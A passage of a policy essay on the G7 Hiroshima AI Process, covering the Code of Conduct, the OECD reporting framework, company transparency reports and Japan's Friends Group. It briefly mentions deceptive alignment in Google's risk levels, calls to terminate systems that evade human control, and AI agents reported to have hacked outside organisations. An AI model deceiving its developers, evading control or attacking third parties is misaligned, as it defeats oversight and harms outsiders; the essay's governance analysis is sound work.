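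Technical standards could supply the detail that the Code leaves out. In *Towards Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, Gerundino, Hearn and colleagues (2024) use action 1 as an example and propose standards that would describe the types of risk, the criteria and methods for assessing them, the documents required and the way to evaluate results. Action 10 already encourages work on standards, so the G7 could keep the Code short and leave the detail to standards bodies. Until they provide it, each developer has to supply its own method.

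The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group that belongs to the process's own Partners' Community, objects to the reliance on voluntary action. In a June 2025 statement to G7 leaders, it welcomed the first company reports but argued that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". According to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, it urged the leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law. It made four recommendations:

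- ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights
- ban AI technologies that violate human rights, and require the termination of systems that evade human control
- ensure transparency, human oversight and a means of contesting decisions wherever AI affects people's rights
- adopt the recommendations of the G7's data protection authorities

CAIDP is right about the Code's limits. None of the eleven actions gives a person harmed by an AI system a claim against its developer, or requires a developer to shut down a system it can no longer control. The G7 does not present the Code as a substitute for law. In the preamble, it asks organisations to follow the actions while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" approaches. CAIDP's demand is therefore compatible with the text, but not with a policy of relying on the Code alone.

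Habuka and Socol de la Osa also argue for a non-binding text. Companies may follow it as good practice or because they expect regulation, parties can refer to it in contracts, and courts may consider it when deciding liability. Governments can build it into their own rules, as Japan did when it put the Guiding Principles into its AI Guidelines for Business. These routes to influence are plausible, but the Code cannot compel companies, courts or governments to take them.

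The strongest argument for a voluntary code is that countries with different legal systems can share it, as the EU and Japan do. The G7 also finished the Code quickly, just over five months after the summit that mandated it, whereas more than five years passed between the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act and the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. The EU has since postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

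The claim that a voluntary text is also quick to revise has less support. The G7 calls the Code a "living document" and promises to review it "as necessary", but sets no date. CAIDP's chronology of the process, which runs to March 2026, records new members, meetings and reporting arrangements but no revised Code.

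## Company reports, partner countries and Iida's speeches, 2024 to 2026

During Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 had the OECD develop the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire in which organisations publicly explain how they apply the Code of Conduct. Meanwhile, Japan gathered supporting governments into the Friends Group, and Iida promoted the process at international meetings.

### How the Reporting Framework works

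The OECD drafted the questionnaire with help from companies, academics and civil society, and tested it between 9 July and 6 September 2024. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part in the pilot, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The framework opened on 7 February 2025. In its first version, the OECD accepted reports only from organisations based in OECD or GPAI member countries, or in countries that adhere to the OECD's AI Recommendation. China is in none of these groups, so developers based there could not submit reports.

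The first questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and protecting information
- publishing information about advanced AI systems
- internal governance and the handling of incidents
- labelling and tracing AI-generated content
- research on safety and on risks to society
- using AI to advance human and global interests

Each organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the answers before publishing them in full. It gives no scores, and careless and careful reports appear on the same website in the same format. It also warns that recognition under the framework's brand is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code.

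In a session that Iida chaired at the December 2024 Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh, the OECD's Audrey Plonk said the reporting framework would turn voluntary tools from "nice words on paper" into a body of information. She said people could then compare practices "in an apples-to-apples way".

Iida has described the framework as a way to get companies to follow the Code. At a University of Tokyo event in November 2025, he said that the reports give users, markets and policymakers information about safety. He added that companies that report voluntarily should earn trust, which should bring them business.

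### One question about risk

The G7 did not define "unreasonable risks" in action 1 of the Code, and the OECD left the definition to companies. The first question in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* is how an organisation defines or classifies types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks".

OpenAI answered in April 2025 with its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*. Its Preparedness Framework, a company policy on dangerous capabilities, requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability or further develops one with "Critical" capability. The company also sorts risks in general into three groups: acceptable, requiring mitigation and unacceptable. It defines unacceptable risks as "above tolerance" and responds to them by redesigning the system, escalating the matter or avoiding the risk.

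According to this answer, OpenAI has one stopping point before release and another during development, which is more definite than anything in the Code. But "above tolerance" only restates "unacceptable", and OpenAI does not explain in the answer what a model must be able to do to count as "High" or "Critical", who makes the decision, or whether it has ever held a model back.

Some of OpenAI's other answers are more concrete. For example, before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages. OpenAI refers readers to the document it published with that model for details.

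Anthropic answered the same question with one sentence directing readers to its Transparency Hub. Most of the other answers in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) do the same. The hub may contain more than OpenAI's summary, but a reader has to leave the OECD's website to find out, and Anthropic can change the linked pages without filing a new report.

Google's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* entry describes a different scale, the company's "Critical Capability Levels". One set of levels covers misuse, and another covers deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. OpenAI and Google each chose their own levels, so readers can't tell from the reports alone whether both companies would stop the same model.

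### Reactions to the first reports

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025 and had 20 by June, seven of them from Japanese organisations and six from American ones. The reports from 2025 vary greatly in length. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists 10 pages for the Japanese AI company ABEJA and 23 for Amazon, while Microsoft's report has about 60.

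The OECD wrote that the first reports offered "unprecedented insight into the inner workings of the AI industry". Iida told a session in June 2025 that there was much to learn from the reports, but that they were a "little bit difficult to read and understand", according to the transcript in the Internet Governance Forum's *High-level review of AI governance including the discussion* (2025).

Companies also had trouble with the questionnaire. Japanese researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, according to the OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework*. Their working paper is *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025). Companies found some terms unclear, did not know whom they were writing for, and feared that readers would rank them.

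The uncertainty about readers matters because a regulator might want test results, while a business client might only want to know that a supplier has a policy. Ema and colleagues listed both as possible audiences in slides for a June 2025 workshop, along with the G7 and OECD. The fear of ranking is harder to resolve, because Plonk wanted readers to be able to compare companies, and a fair comparison will make some look worse than others. The interviews covered only organisations that had reported, so they don't show why others did not.

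At the November 2025 event in Tokyo, eight companies described their experience of reporting. ABEJA's representative had struggled with the phrase "unreasonable risk", but said writing the report exposed things he had missed in five years of handling AI governance alone. Rakuten said the work had given separate departments a shared understanding of what the company does with AI. NTT said it had received more enquiries from institutional investors. These accounts probably lean positive, because the organisers wanted to encourage more companies to report.

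KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company, said its coordinator had used ChatGPT to draft the answers, which worked well because the task was largely to rearrange information the company had already made public. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports also rely heavily on earlier publications. For these three companies, at least, the first reports seem to have gathered existing disclosures more than they added new ones.

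Brookings, the Washington think tank that published the study by Bogen and colleagues, independently assessed the framework using the submissions, surveys and interviews. It found that the flexible format let many kinds of organisation take part and helped them internally, but made their reports hard to compare. It also found the framework's purpose unclear, and called for more clarity about the intended audience and stronger verification. The internal benefits may well be real, but they don't help outsiders judge whether a particular model is safe.

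### The 2026 revision

The OECD announced a pilot of a revised questionnaire in March 2026 and tested it with organisations from seven countries. It launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May (OECD, 2026). The new version distinguishes between companies that develop models, companies that build applications on them and organisations that deploy AI systems. The OECD also wanted to make reporting easier for small and medium-sized firms.

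The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* adds tick boxes to many of the open questions. An organisation can tick one to show that it sets extra safeguards for dangerous capabilities, including "dangerous advanced autonomy capabilities". A new written question covers the thresholds at which severe risks "may be considered 'unreasonable'". According to a note, a threshold can depend on what a system can do or on how severe the harm would be. Organisations without formal thresholds can describe how they make decisions instead.

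These changes deal with some of the complaints. Readers can compare ticked boxes more easily than written answers, and companies get more help with the term that puzzled ABEJA. But a ticked box shows only that a company claims to have a practice, and the OECD still does not check the claim. How much readers learn will depend on the written answers.

The new version also covers AI agents, including the risks that arise when several interact. In the testing section, organisations can report whether they isolate test systems from outside networks and restrict those systems' internet access. This addition is timely given the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations.

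The launch was the main sign of the process during France's 2026 G7 presidency. It took place alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting, and the French presidency issued its own press release. The OECD's account of the launch mentions no new commitment by the ministers to the Code itself.

### Who has reported, and who has not

By early December 2025, 24 organisations in eight countries had published reports. The total was only 25 on 4 May 2026, according to CAIDP. By 30 November 2026, the OECD list had 60 reports from 44 organisations, assuming that the one unnamed American entry in each year is Google's. Of the 35 reports published in 2026, 19 came from organisations that had not reported before.

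Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, which had none in 2025. This suggests that its presidency helped to recruit companies. Eight came from Japan and seven from the United States. At the May launch, the OECD listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report. Only about 20 of them had done so by the end of November, although the OECD accepts reports at any time.

The G7 wrote the Code for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", but most of the newcomers are other kinds of organization, such as RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelance workers. The main exception is Cohere, a Canadian developer of large language models. The table shows the position of the best-known model developers.

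| Developer | 2025 report | 2026 report, by 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably (unnamed entry) |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No, although it pledged one |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No, although it pledged one |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

Meta's absence is the most striking, because the company has claimed to support the Code. In Riyadh in December 2024, its representative called Meta "an early adopter of G7 Code of Conduct" and said that developers should be transparent about their models' capabilities and risks. Six months later Meta's policy director, Melinda Claybaugh, sat on Iida's panel and supported moving from principles to practice. Meta has still not filed a report two years after the Riyadh session.

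Meta publishes its models for others to download and adapt, so it has less control over how people use them. Its representative in Riyadh wanted governance to distinguish between the roles of those who develop a model and those who build on it. Version 2.0 makes that distinction, which removes one possible objection to reporting.

Companies outside the reporting framework publish some safety information elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Meta and xAI, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among companies that have published and updated fuller safety frameworks. It says these documents "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority for decisions. A missing report therefore doesn't prove that a company discloses nothing, but it shows that a developer can praise the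 Code and ignore the G7's only system for reporting on it without formal penalty.

### The Friends Group

Japan launched the Friends Group in May 2024 with 49 members. By March 2026 it had 66, alongside a Partners' Community of 38 companies and other organisations, according to MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). Thirty-four members attended that month's meeting in Tokyo, nine at ministerial level. Brazil, whose representative had argued in Kyoto in 2023 for an overarching discussion at the UN, came as an observer.

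Membership commits a country to very little. MIC describes the members and partners as supporting "the spirit" of the process. At the Tokyo meeting they produced the Action Plan 2026, which sets out voluntary steps for members to take over the following year on AI governance and on using AI in society. MIC's account mentions no duty to change national law or to make companies report, and no penalty for a government that does nothing.

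The group may still be useful for spreading the framework and offering practical help. At the same meeting, the World Bank announced an AI academy to build skills in poorer countries. Iida had said at the November 2025 event that he hoped the meeting would bring more countries, and eventually companies from around the world, into the Reporting Framework. So far the published reports come from 11 countries.

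### Iida's views on governance

Iida's public remarks in this period were mostly brief, because he was usually chairing the discussion or opening an event. In June 2025, after the Indian official Abhishek Singh spoke about using AI to widen access to education and health care, Iida responded that the "ultimate objective" of governance was to use the technology "as much as possible, but also without concern".

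On this view, the main reason to reduce AI's risks is to make people willing to use it. That fits both his argument that reporting earns trust and trust brings business, and the Japanese government's aim of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. This view offers less guidance about a system that might be too dangerous to use.

He also argued that countries' approaches will differ because their social, cultural and historical conditions do, but that they still need a common foundation. He suggested democratic values, transparency, accountability and data protection, which was essentially the G7's 2023 position. He evidently also valued the EU's code of practice, even though he prefers soft law and the code supports a binding law. He made a point of praising its drafting, which he found open to all stakeholders, and said the drafters had taken into account many of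 the comments Japanese companies submitted.

Iida was cautious about the United Nations, which was then preparing a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. He said its role would be "very important, but we need to avoid duplication". The European Commission's Juha Heikkilä had just made a similar point, and Claybaugh had complained about the growing number of frameworks. Officials and companies can follow only so many negotiations, and overlapping texts may conflict.

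But much of the work Iida wanted to avoid duplicating had taken place in the G7 and the OECD, where most countries have no seat. Singh's priorities on the same panel were affordable computing power, training data in more languages and the skills to test AI systems. The Code offers little help with any of these. The Friends Group gives more governments a place in the process, but they joined after the G7 had settled the text.

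Iida said Japan's AI law, which parliament had passed the month before, contained "a lot of reflections" from the OECD's AI principles, but he did not specify which provisions he meant. Ema told the November event that the law calls for transparency and accountability, and that a Hiroshima report could help a company prepare, although filing one does not amount to compliance. NEC said one reason it joined was that it expected the international work to influence Japanese policy.

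Iida did not address catastrophic risk or loss of control over AI in any of these three appearances, the latest in November 2025. In Riyadh, a French ambassador said that the question of catastrophic risk "still matters" and would be part of the Paris summit in February 2025. Iida was short of time and moved on to the next speaker. His silence is weak evidence of his views, because he was chairing and poor sound left gaps in the transcript.

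Satoshi Kurihara, president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, also spoke at the November event. He said that AI might change from a tool into something people entrust with their judgment, and he doubted that a company that came to dominate the field would follow the rules. Such a company would be a serious problem for Iida's approach, because it would have less need of the trust that voluntary reporting is supposed to earn.
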